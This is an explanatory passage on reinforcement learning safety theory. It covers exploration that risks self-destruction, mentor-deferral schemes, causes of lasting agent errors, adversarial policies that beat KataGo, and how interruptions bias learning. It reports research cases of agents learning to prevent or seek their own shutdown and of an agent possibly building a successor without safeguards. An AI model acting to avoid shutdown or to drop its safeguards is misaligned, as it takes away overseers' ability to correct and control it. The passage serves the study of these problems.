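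An event E is "accessible" if a recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring and some computable recipe of actions, lasting k steps, causes E with a probability greater than ε every time it is followed from that situation. The value of ε must be fixed and above zero. For the vacuum cleaner, the situation might be "in the hall, facing the stairs" and the recipe "forward, three times".

The proof rests on a "try everything" lemma. If a recognisable situation recurs infinitely often, the agent will follow every computable recipe from it, for any number of steps, infinitely often. The simplest case is a recipe with one step, such as pressing a switch on the wall:

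1. Suppose the robot presses the switch twice and then never again, although it keeps driving past.
2. Imagine a second environment that matches the true one until the third press and pays the maximum reward at every step after it. A program that can simulate the true environment can simulate this one too, because it only has to count presses as well. The guarantee must therefore hold in the second environment.
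3. The robot never makes the third press, so it sees the same things in both environments and behaves the same way.
4. Because the true environment has no heaven, the value of the robot's policy stays below 1 by some margin. Its value in the second environment is just as low, since the robot doesn't press the switch there either.
5. Yet in the second environment, pressing the switch would be worth 1 every time the robot drives past. The gap between the optimal value and the robot's own value never closes, which contradicts the guarantee.

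The robot must therefore press a third time, and by the same argument a fourth and a fifth. The result extends to longer recipes by induction. If the agent carries out the first m − 1 steps of a recipe infinitely often, it is infinitely often one step away from an imagined heaven, so by the argument above it must take the last step. Lattimore and Hutter's "up" and "down" example also used a second environment that differs from the first only where the agent never looks.

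By the lemma, the agent keeps following the recipe that can cause destruction as long as destruction stays accessible. Each attempt causes destruction with probability at least ε, so the chance of surviving j attempts is at most (1 − ε)^j, which goes to zero as j grows. With ε = 0.001, this upper bound is about 37% after 1,000 attempts and 0.005% after 10,000. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for weakly optimal agents, but only for dangers that are accessible in a positive fraction of all steps, because a weakly optimal agent may neglect rarer situations.

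One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might spend the rest of his life missing something huge. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have to jump to find out.

An agent that dies this way still meets the standard, as does one in Lattimore and Hutter's inescapable "hell". *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that an agent can even achieve weak asymptotic optimality by steering into traps, where the best policy is easy to find. The documentation of *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, therefore recommends some skepticism about asymptotic optimality.

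### Objections to the premises

The guarantee covers every computable environment, including worlds where the third press of a light switch brings paradise. In the discussion under Cohen's forum post on the paper, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader objects that the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so a real agent can do well without testing whether they have. Cohen agrees that one can be pretty sure about physics, but replies that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty, an agent must still either forgo knowledge or risk destruction.

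The reader's objection limits the theorem, because step 2 of the proof needs the imagined heaven to be in the class of environments. If a designer rules out such heavens, the proof no longer works. Nobody promises that a driving system will learn to do well in every computable world, so the theorem doesn't predict that such a system will wreck itself. The theorem also gives no timetable for the attempts. They may become increasingly rare, and a robot with a ten-year service life may never make the fatal one.

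Narrowing the class of environments doesn't remove the dilemma, because Kosoy's example has only two environments. If a system doesn't already know which of two untried actions is fatal, it has to risk one or take neither. How often practical systems face this choice depends on what they already know, which the theorem doesn't address.

Designers could also give up asymptotic optimality and build a Bayes-optimal agent, which may stop exploring and so survive. Cohen replies that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior. Bayes-optimality therefore doesn't ensure any particular degree of caution.

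The assumption that there is no heaven is milder than it sounds, because it allows maximal rewards infinitely often, as long as they don't fill nearly all of the future that the agent cares about. A designer could break the assumption by giving the agent almost the full reward forever. An agent that recognised this could stop exploring, but Cohen and colleagues remark that this would basically amount to freezing its policy. They also show that the asymptotically optimal agents researchers had described, namely Thompson sampling, Inq and BayesExp (an agent that explores in bursts while it expects to learn enough), try everything whether or not there is a heaven.

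The accessibility condition is easier to criticize, because "incapacitated" covers some harmless outcomes. Cohen and colleagues concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it cannot destroy itself. They have in mind agents acting in the wider world, which they compare to patients in mental hospitals that withhold pens, because removing every means of self-destruction also removes much else. But a robot whose owner installs a stair gate has also lost access to one kind of destruction, and it is no worse off. An agent whose chance of being destroyed shrinks towards zero also counts as incapacitated, since the definition requires a fixed ε.

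The theorem doesn't determine which of the two outcomes will occur, so people can influence it by changing the agent's surroundings. Cohen and colleagues compare this to raising children. Parents keep a child's surroundings safe enough that the child may break an arm but not their neck, until the child knows enough to judge which unfamiliar things to avoid.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

An agent can learn about dangerous actions more safely by watching somebody who avoids them. Cohen and colleagues use this idea in an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. At each step, it either takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs or lets a *mentor* choose. The mentor might be a person or a trusted program.

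Mentee decides when to hand over by estimating how much it would learn. It starts with two priors, one over possible environments and one over possible mentors. For every length m, it calculates how far its beliefs would move, in bits, if the mentor acted for m steps. The probability of deferring is

β = Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min{1, (η/m) V(m, k)}.

V(m, k) is the expected gain from m steps of mentoring as Mentee estimated it k steps ago, with k running from 0 to m − 1. The constant η sets how readily the agent defers. The weights add up to 1, so β is never more than 1. Counting recent estimates as well as the current one gives mentoring a real chance of lasting all m steps, which matters if the agent learns the lesson only at the end.

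Cohen and colleagues prove that β goes to zero and that, in the limit, the value of Mentee's policy is at least that of the mentor's. The proof assumes that the priors include the true environment and the true mentor, and that the agent does not look further and further ahead over time. A constant γ ensures the latter. As with Inq, the priors leave only a finite amount to learn, so β cannot exceed any fixed positive level infinitely often.

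The experiment used a 10 × 10 grid with walls, traps and reward dispensers. Each square held a trap with probability 0.2. Dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. An agent that fell into a trap received −30 at every step forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, that adds up to −3,000, a loss about 40 times as large as the total reward an agent could get by standing on a dispenser. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

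Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, all of which explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor, because it learned to return to the dispensers. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. The mentor did the task poorly but always avoided danger, so the experiment doesn't show how Mentee would perform with a mentor who sometimes makes a fatal mistake.

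Mentee has two weaknesses even with a perfect mentor. Its exploration is safe, but it can still enter a trap when it is not exploring, if it wrongly predicts that the trap will give high reward. The theorem also compares Mentee only with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's current position, so the guarantee holds even if Mentee has already destroyed itself, because the mentor could do no better from there.

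### Pessimism about anything new

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, address the danger on ordinary steps. They give the agent a prior under which rewards may fall as low as some large negative number −L, although true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. It hands control to a mentor whenever the best value it can expect drops to −1 or below, on a scale where a reward of 1 for ever is worth 1. With L = 999, a 0.2% probability of receiving −999 for ever is enough to trigger the handover.

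The safety proof reverses the argument about the switch. The agent's hypotheses include worlds that match everything so far but give a reward of −L forever once some event E first happens. The shorter the program that recognises E, the more probability these worlds get. If that program has K(E) bits and L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), for some constant C, the agent's own choices never trigger E until a mentor has triggered it. So if E is a catastrophe and the mentors always avoid it, the agent avoids it too.

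Each additional bit in the description of E doubles the L required, and a catastrophe that takes 100 bits to describe needs an L above 10³⁰. Ebtekar and Cohen prove an upper limit on how often the agent defers for safety, but that limit grows in proportion to L, so it would also be enormous.

The agent also defers to its mentors at random, to learn what they know. This lets it match or beat its best mentor on all but a fraction of steps that shrinks to zero, again judged from the agent's current position. The rate of random deferral also falls to zero, but slowly. With γ = 0.99 and the schedule in the theorem, mentors would still choose about 70% of the actions around step one million and about 4% around step one trillion.

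Ebtekar and Cohen add that no program can compute the agent exactly and that the agent can't tell good novelties from bad ones. It may never produce a result that requires better work than any mentor can do. It might also build a successor without the same safeguards, which a mentor may be unable to stop.

### How often an agent has to ask

A mentor's time is limited, so how often the agent asks for help matters as much as how safely it acts. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study the rate of asking in a model where the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. The agent never sees these probabilities and learns only by asking the mentor what to do. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over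 the whole run minus the agent's.

They also assume *local generalisation*: advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Write μ(x, y) for the payoff of action y in situation x, and m(x) for the mentor's action there. For any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the situations and L is now a constant that limits how fast advice goes stale.

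Letting the agent ask a mentor for help isn't enough on its own. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the rate of asking goes to zero, the worst-case regret goes to 1. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

To see why, suppose an agent makes a million choices between two actions, in situations that fall at random on a line from 0 to 1. Divide the line into 10,000 equal sections. In each section one action is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help in the next. The dangerous action's risk is zero at the edges of a section and rises to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, which satisfies local generalisation with L = 1. An agent that asks 1,000 times learns the answer in at most 1,000 sections. In the others it can only guess, so it chooses the dangerous action about 450,000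 times, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding disaster throughout is at most about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

No single guess in this example is reckless. The agent fails because the mentor's policy has no pattern to learn, and for longer runs the proof uses more sections. The result is much better if the policy has a pattern. Plaut and colleagues require the policy to come from a known class with finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is nearer than x metres" have a VC dimension of 1. No such rule brakes for a far obstacle but not a near one, so a few answers narrow down x. The situations must also not be too concentrated in a few places. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the class must have a finite *Littlestone dimension*,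 which is a stricter requirement.

Under these conditions, the algorithm's total regret and its rate of asking the mentor both go to zero as the run gets longer. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks at random now and then, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor. This keeps wrong actions rare. Before acting, it checks whether the mentor has recommended the same action in a similar situation, and asks if not. Because of local generalisation, any wrong action it still takes is nearly as safe as the right one.

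An agent can avoid catastrophe without doing its job well, just as a car that never leaves the garage avoids crashes. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues therefore adds ordinary rewards and lets actions change the state permanently. The agent never resets and may never see the same state twice. Regret now compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and chooses their own actions. This closes the loophole in Mentee's guarantee, because an agent that enters Hell while the mentor enters Heaven has nearly the maximum regret.

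The proof divides the loss into two parts: the agent may act worse than the mentor would in the same state, and it may end up in worse states. Local generalisation bounds both, because a nearly right action leads to nearly the same distribution of next states. Both the regret and the number of questions then grow no faster than about

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)),

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. This is sublinear for every n, but only just when n is large. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a million steps would take about 32,000 questions with one dimension, 530,000 with ten and 930,000 with a hundred. To bring the rate down to one question per hundred steps, an agent with ten dimensions would need a run of 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues point out that an earlier bound by Ortner and Ryabko, for infinite state spaces where every mistake is recoverable, has the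 same exponent. The cost in high dimensions therefore seems to come from the size of the state space more than from the danger.

Local generalisation is plausible in some descriptions of the world and false in others. Plaut and colleagues give the example of an X-ray in which a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry about the same cancer risk. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, local generalisation would hold only in a description that placed the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know the full description, but it must measure exactly how far each new state is from those it has asked about. In practice this would take a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

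Kosoy's theorem rests on different assumptions. The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, one of them true, each describing an MDP with finitely many states and the advisor's behaviour in it. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take an optimal action with at least some fixed probability ε. The agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. It takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis it has not ruled out, the advisor might take that action. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor.

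The agent's reward then approaches that of the optimal policy as γ approaches 1, even if the advisor is mostly mediocre. Plaut and colleagues only guarantee performance close to the mentor's. If 1/(1 − γ) is the agent's horizon, Kosoy's bound on regret grows as the horizon to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations grows as the horizon to the power 1/4. With a horizon of 10,000 steps, these factors are 1,000 and 10. The regret bound is weaker than the finite total loss that Cohen and colleagues attribute to Kosoy's learner, and its constants are large. With ten hypotheses, and ignoring an unspecified constant, the horizon must exceed several million steps before the bound is smaller than the most the agent could lose.

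Kosoy argues that no agent can avoid traps without prior knowledge, and that this knowledge already exists for any task a person can do. The difficulty is getting it into the program. Developers now usually do this with pretraining and recorded data, but these theorems don't measure how much either helps. The agent in the 2025 paper starts out knowing nothing about its environment, and Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial data set could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks. A pretrained system may therefore need far less help than the bounds suggest. It may also mistake an unfamiliar situation for a familiar one and not ask for help. The theorem excludes this error by assuming that the agent measures distances perfectly.

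## Why errors remain after long training

An agent that has survived its exploration will still make mistakes after its designers set ε to zero to stop it taking random actions. The convergence theorems for Q-learning and Sarsa assume unlimited experience, a separate table entry for every state and action, and full knowledge of the current state. They also assume a world that stays the same and pauses while the agent chooses an action. None of these assumptions fully holds for agents in real use.

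### Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates

Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the agent's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, which is about 1.54 on average. So although each estimate is right on average, the agent tends to overrate the action it prefers.

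With a hundred times as much data on each action, the overestimate shrinks to about 0.15. But an agent visits many states, some of them only a few times.

The overestimate does harm when the agent knows some actions better than others. If we add an eleventh action worth 0.5, and the agent knows this value exactly, at least one of the ten worthless actions will still look better about 97% of the time. An agent that keeps learning will try the overrated action and lower its estimate, but an agent that learns only from old records can't do this.

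Q-learning also passes the error back to earlier states, because it updates each estimate using the highest estimate in the next state. With γ = 0.9, an overestimate of 1.54 adds about 1.39 to the estimates one step earlier, where the agent again picks the highest. If the estimates in every state have new errors of this size, they settle at about 14 on average, although every action is worth 0. Double Q-learning reduces the problem by keeping two tables built from separate data, one to choose the action and the other to score it. This removes the upward bias in the score in this example, but the choice can still be wrong.

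Agents with limited data can also miss rare dangers. If a shortcut breaks the robot's wheel once in 10,000 trips, about 90% of robots will have no breakage in their first 1,000 trips. Those robots will estimate that the shortcut is harmless.

### Neural networks that generalise badly

A robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so a table with one row per image is useless. Developers instead use a neural network, which computes the estimates from the image using many adjustable numbers called weights. Correcting the estimate for one image changes the weights, which also changes the estimates for other images. This lets the robot recognise a crumb it has never seen, but it can also make a correct estimate wrong.

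In off-policy learning, such errors can grow without limit. Suppose a network has a single weight w and estimates the value of situation A as w and of situation B as 2w. A leads to B, B ends the task, and there is no reward, so w should be 0. With γ = 0.9, the target for A is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, higher than the current estimate of w. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update at A multiplies w by 1.08, and each update at B multiplies it by 0.6.

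An agent that follows this route visits A and B equally often, so w shrinks towards 0. But the data may come from an older policy that usually did something else at B, and records of those other actions aren't evidence about the new policy. If the usable data contains seven or more updates at A for each one at B, w grows forever.

Practical systems show related failures. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) trained agents on fixed records of simulated bodies, generated by policies that had reached about 75% of their final performance. D4PG, an algorithm that did very well when it could gather its own data, failed to learn any of the four tasks, while a method that stayed closer to the recorded behaviour reached a decent level on two. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues attribute such failures in earlier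 work to overconfident value estimates combined with poor generalisation outside the data.

Noise makes the instability worse. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained simulated bodies for a million steps to walk or run, while adding random errors to their observations or actions. Even mild observation noise badly impaired learning on the two harder tasks. In the most difficult settings, learning failed mainly because value estimates diverged, as w does above.

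### Situations that look the same

An agent can also go wrong because its sensors miss something important. Suppose a robot vacuum passes two junctions that look identical to its camera. It should turn left at one and right at the other, and a wrong turn brings it back to the same junction. If it always turns left, it will circle forever at the junction where it should turn right. The best policy that uses only the current image is to flip a coin, which takes two attempts per junction on average, while a robot that could tell the junctions apart would need only one. More training on single images won't help, because the images don't show which junction the robot has reached.

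Memory often solves this, since the robot can work out where it is from the turns it has already made. Designers therefore give agents several recent observations at once, or use networks that carry information between steps.

Some important facts leave little trace in an agent's recent observations. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) gives the examples of wear on a motor, build-up in a pipe and the mental state of somebody using a recommender system. To the agent, such hidden causes look like randomness or a world that keeps changing. A worn pump moves less water in response to the same command, so a policy that was right last year may now be wrong.

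### A world bigger than the agent

In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the *big world hypothesis*, which holds that the world is too large and complex for any agent to learn completely. If so, an agent does best to keep adjusting its limited knowledge to its current circumstances.

Suppose a vacuum cleaner has only enough memory to record which room is dirtier. The kitchen is dirtier in winter and the hall in summer. If the robot settles permanently on one room, it is wrong half the year. If it keeps learning and takes a week to notice each change, it is wrong two weeks a year. A robot with a calendar and more memory could store both rules and stop learning. So even if the world repeats itself perfectly, whether an agent has to keep learning depends on its capacity relative to the complexity of its world.

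Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, make this precise for agents that predict what they will observe next. They measure an agent's capacity by how much information its memory holds about its past. They prove that its long-run error is the sum of two parts:

error = forgetting + implasticity.

Forgetting is the loss of useful information the agent once had. Implasticity is the failure to take in useful information from new observations. An agent that has stopped learning takes in nothing, so its error from implasticity never goes away if new observations keep containing useful information it lacks. But Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that replacing old information with new may gain nothing if every part of the past is equally informative about the future.

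The designer imposes the size limit in this model. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) instead derive the limit by treating the agent as a program that runs inside its environment. One such environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid in which each cell turns black or white depending on its eight neighbours. Patterns in the grid can carry out any computation, so they can run an agent. But the agent occupies only a finite patch of the grid, so it is always smaller than its world.

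Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an agent is suboptimal if it stops learning, but only if its goal is to maximise a quantity they call *interactivity*:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past).

K(future) is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future observations and actions, and K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that does so given the agent's past. Interactivity is high when behaviour is complex but predictable from experience. Since no program can compute K in general, the theorem instead measures interactivity as the error of a predictor frozen now minus the error of one that keeps learning. If the agent stops learning, the two predictors are identical and this difference is zero.

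The result therefore follows almost directly from the choice of goal. It doesn't show that an agent collecting ordinary rewards, such as grams of dirt, must keep learning forever. The two-seasons example better supports that claim, but it depends on the robot having very little memory.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the view that people may eventually be able to simulate the world in full. An agent trained in such a simulator could work in the real world without further learning. Nobody has settled which view is right. Until such simulators exist, a deployed agent will encounter things missing from its training.

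### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Long training can destroy a network's ability to learn, which makes further training useless. Researchers call this *loss of plasticity*. It differs from forgetting because the network may remember old tasks and still fail to learn new ones.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, showed the effect by training networks on a sequence of thousands of image tasks. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, and all the tasks were about equally hard. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a simple linear network, or worse.

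Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant to walk with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The ant's performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, even though the floor never changed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every attempt. Most of the network's units had become almost inactive. Continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a tiny share of the least-used units to random values, was the most effective remedy.

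Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, point out that most experiments switch abruptly between unrelated tasks. When they blended each task gradually into the next, networks lost much less plasticity. The standard tests may therefore exaggerate the danger for a robot whose surroundings change slowly. But abrupt task changes can't be the whole explanation, because the ant's performance collapsed even though the floor never changed. Even when the task is fixed, a reinforcement learning agent's behaviour changes as it learns, which changes the data it collects.

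Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested for plasticity loss in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters (weights). The models learned to predict text in eight languages, one after another, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, a language it had not seen, and measured how quickly it improved. Every model eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese, but larger models did so later. Doubling the number of parameters made the decline start about 1.8 times later. By this trend, a model with a billion parameters would start to decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. Smaller models also lost plasticity when the researchers mixed all eight languages throughout training.

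The effect was small enough that differences between the languages often hid it. These models also learned from text rather than rewards, so the experiment doesn't measure how fast a reinforcement learning agent of the same size would decline.

Researchers still don't agree on the causes. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for PPO agents that choose continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a joint. Such an agent draws each action at random from around a preferred value, with a spread σ that tends to shrink during training. Grieco and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the curvature of the function PPO optimises grows in proportion to 1/σ². Halving the spread therefore quadruples the curvature, so an update that used to be safe may overshoot. They support the link with results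 from standard tests and a real seven-joint robot arm.

If they are right, reducing exploration to stop such agents from losing reward to random actions can also make learning unstable. Bordne and Biedenkapp tested another remedy, resetting the networks every 200,000 steps. This improved learning on their two harder tasks, and the advantage grew with observation noise, but it did not solve the most difficult settings, where value estimates diverged.

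### A world that does not wait

Standard reinforcement learning works like a board game, in which the world stands still until the agent has chosen. A real robot keeps rolling while its network computes. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, split the reward that an agent loses in such a world into three parts:

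real-time regret = learning + inaction + delay.

The learning part is the usual loss from having to explore and learn. The inaction part is the loss from steps on which the agent has no action ready and a default behaviour takes over, such as standing still or repeating the last command. The delay part is the loss from acting on an old observation.

Suppose the environment advances one step every 50 milliseconds and the agent needs 200 milliseconds per decision, starting each one only after finishing the last. The agent then supplies an action on one step in four, and the default behaviour applies on the other three, or 900 of the 1,200 steps in a minute. If the default earns 0.1 less reward per step than the best action, the agent loses 90 units of reward a minute. More training won't reduce this loss, because even a perfect network can't act on steps that pass before it finishes deciding.

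Running several decision processes in parallel can remove this loss. With four processes started 50 milliseconds apart, an action is ready at every step. The starts must be staggered because otherwise all four actions would arrive together and three would be wasted.

However, each action is still a response to what the agent saw 200 milliseconds earlier. This doesn't matter if the world is fully predictable, because the agent can learn which action will be right four steps later. Suppose instead that at each step the most likely next state occurs only 90% of the time. The chance that at least one of the four steps turns out differently is

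1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34.

In the worst case, the agent makes about a third of its decisions for a situation that did not arise. Adding more processes doesn't reduce this fraction. Reducing it requires a faster network or a more predictable world.

Riemer and colleagues tested this on video games that kept running while the agent computed. In Tetris, agents that made one decision at a time did no better than random play once their networks had a million parameters or more. Staggered processes let much larger networks play well. In the Atari game Krull, which is fairly predictable, agents using staggered processes beat the human score despite long delays. In Boxing, where the opponent moves unpredictably, delay made it very hard to match human play. Each process ran on its own processor core, and the number of processes needed grew in proportion to the time per decision, so this solution can require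 many cores.

Designers can also reduce the delay inside a network. In *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Anokin, Rishav and colleagues (2025) run all layers of a network at once, each on a different observation. If a network has four layers that take 50 milliseconds each, it can produce an action every 50 milliseconds, but each action is still based on an observation that is 200 milliseconds old. Anokin and colleagues add shortcuts that let the newest observation skip most of the layers. The agent combines this quick, rough processing of the newest observation with fuller processing of slightly older ones. In many of their tests, this worked about as well as a network with no delay, provided that a single layer was fast enough.

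### Small error rates over long tasks

An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right sounds reliable. But if every step has the same 0.1% chance of error, whatever happened before, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

At 99.99% per step, the chance is about 90%, and at 99% it is about 1 in 23,000.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose an agent still gets 99.9% of its steps right on average, but makes no errors in 99 tasks out of 100. In the remaining task it gets a tenth of the steps wrong, perhaps because a sensor is dirty. Retrying that task won't help until somebody cleans the sensor.

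One error can also lead to others. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step of a 1,000-step task. If its first mistake takes it into situations that its training never covered, and it gets every later step wrong, it will get about 370 steps wrong on average. If it gets back on course immediately after each mistake, it will average only one.

Recovery therefore matters as much as accuracy. If the agent notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, the chance of finishing 1,000 steps without an unrepaired error rises from 37% to about 90%. Recovery doesn't help with mistakes that nobody can undo, such as a fall down the stairs.

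### Nine challenges and their combined effect

Several of these causes usually occur together. In their 2019 paper, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list nine challenges that keep reinforcement learning out of practical use:

1. learning from few samples on the real system
2. delays in sensors, actions or rewards
3. large numbers of possible states and actions
4. safety limits that the agent must rarely or never break
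5. hidden state and a changing world
6. rewards that are vague or combine several goals
7. decisions that have to be fast
8. learning from fixed records
9. explaining the policy to the people who operate the system.

The 2020 study by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues measured the effect of all but the last of these difficulties on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid body walk. Agents mostly coped with late rewards until the delay reached about 100 steps, but late observations or actions hurt their performance at much shorter delays. When the researchers changed a physical property after training, such as the length of the pole, the trained policy often failed completely.

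They then combined mild versions of most of these difficulties. Actions and observations arrived three steps late and rewards ten steps late. Sensors occasionally stuck or dropped out for a single step, with a little noise added. Agents had come close to their best scores with each difficulty on its own. The table gives the D4PG algorithm's average scores, out of a maximum of about 1,000.

| Difficulties | Cart and pole | Two legs | Four legs | Humanoid |
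|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| Mild | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| Medium | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1 |
| Hard | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1 |

Good results on each difficulty separately are therefore weak evidence that an agent is ready for use. The scores are from 2020, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that they hadn't designed the agents to handle the difficulties. Newer methods, such as the shortcuts of Anokin and colleagues, deal with some of these problems.

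### Whether scale removes the errors

More data and larger networks reduce many of these errors, but some of the results above suggest that scale alone will not remove them all. Larger language models lose plasticity later, but Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that size alone is unlikely to prevent this. Larger networks also take longer to compute, which increases the loss from inaction and delay unless the designers add hardware.

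Go is a good test because it avoids most of the nine challenges. Players can see the whole board, the rules never change, the program can practise without limit, and the reward is winning. KataGo, a program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength.

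One opponent that beats KataGo, a top Go program, loses to human amateurs. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save the stones. Such positions are probably rare when strong programs play each other, so KataGo had little chance to learn about them. The trick also worked against other top programs, and a human expert learned to win with it without a computer's help.

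The attackers found this weakness by training against a fixed copy of KataGo, and an ordinary opponent would be unlikely to discover it by chance. The result shows that a program can be superhuman on average and still fail badly in situations a beginner could handle, but not that KataGo often blunders in normal play.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to repair the weakness in three ways: training on hand-made examples of it, training repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped attacks researchers already knew about, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring.

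## How interruptions bias what an agent learns

Agents make mistakes both during training and long after it, so people will sometimes have to stop them. Cutting the power or overriding a command is usually easy, but an agent that is still learning also learns from the interruption, and it may learn something nobody intended.

Orseau and Armstrong illustrate this with a warehouse robot. It can stay inside and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside, which gives no reward in itself, and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. The designers gave carrying boxes the bigger reward because it matters more. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down quickly and carry it inside.

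Suppose the robot, once outside, can carry one box a minute, and γ = 0.9. Sorting forever is then worth 6, while going outside and carrying forever is worth 9. Now suppose that in half of its minutes outside, rain makes the robot earn nothing and start again from indoors. The value of always going out falls to about 3.1, while sorting is still worth 6. A robot that learns accurately from this experience will stay inside even when it isn't raining.

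The learning algorithm has worked correctly. In the robot's records, half of all minutes spent outside end with the robot back indoors and no reward, so the algorithm treats the rescue as part of the task.

If the rescues will go on forever, the robot is arguably right to stay in. Orseau and Armstrong are concerned with cases where the interruptions will stop. The announcement of their paper gives the example of a Mars rover that trains on Earth, where staff shut it down and return it to the start whenever it leaves the test area. Nobody will do that on Mars, so the rover shouldn't learn to rely on it.

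An agent can also learn to seek interruptions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) points out that if shutdown gives a return of zero, an agent gains by preventing it when it expects a positive return from continuing, and by causing it when it expects a negative one. For example, a robot that loses a point for every minute a job remains unfinished would do best to get itself switched off if the job is hopeless. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) remarks that such an agent is fairly safe but not very useful.

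### Deleting the evidence and paying compensation

Deleting every interrupted episode before the agent learns from it does not always remove the bias. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a forum post that Orseau and Armstrong cite, gives an example. Action b leads to an average reward of 1/2. Action a leads half the time to a reward of 2/3 and half the time to a dead end with no reward, so its average reward is only 1/3.

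Suppose an operator interrupts the agent whenever it reaches the dead end, and the software deletes those episodes. In the remaining records, action a yields 2/3 every time. The agent now prefers a, so it reaches the dead end more often and the operator has to interrupt it more. The bias remains even if the operator occasionally doesn't interrupt.

Armstrong had earlier proposed a different fix, which is to give the agent extra reward equal to what it loses by being interrupted. In the warehouse, a robot that is already outside can expect a total reward of 10. If it is rescued, it earns nothing for that minute and is back indoors, where it can expect 9, worth 8.1 after discounting. An extra reward of 1.9 makes up the difference, so the robot has no reason to avoid or seek rescue. But that amount is correct only if the estimates used to calculate it are correct, and Orseau and Armstrong describe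 the proposal as a first attempt that dealt with the bias from a single interruption.

### Changing the agent's behaviour instead of its world

Orseau and Armstrong's own solution is to make the interruption look like something the agent did. Instead of a person carrying the robot indoors, a signal makes the robot drive indoors itself. Their framework has three parts:

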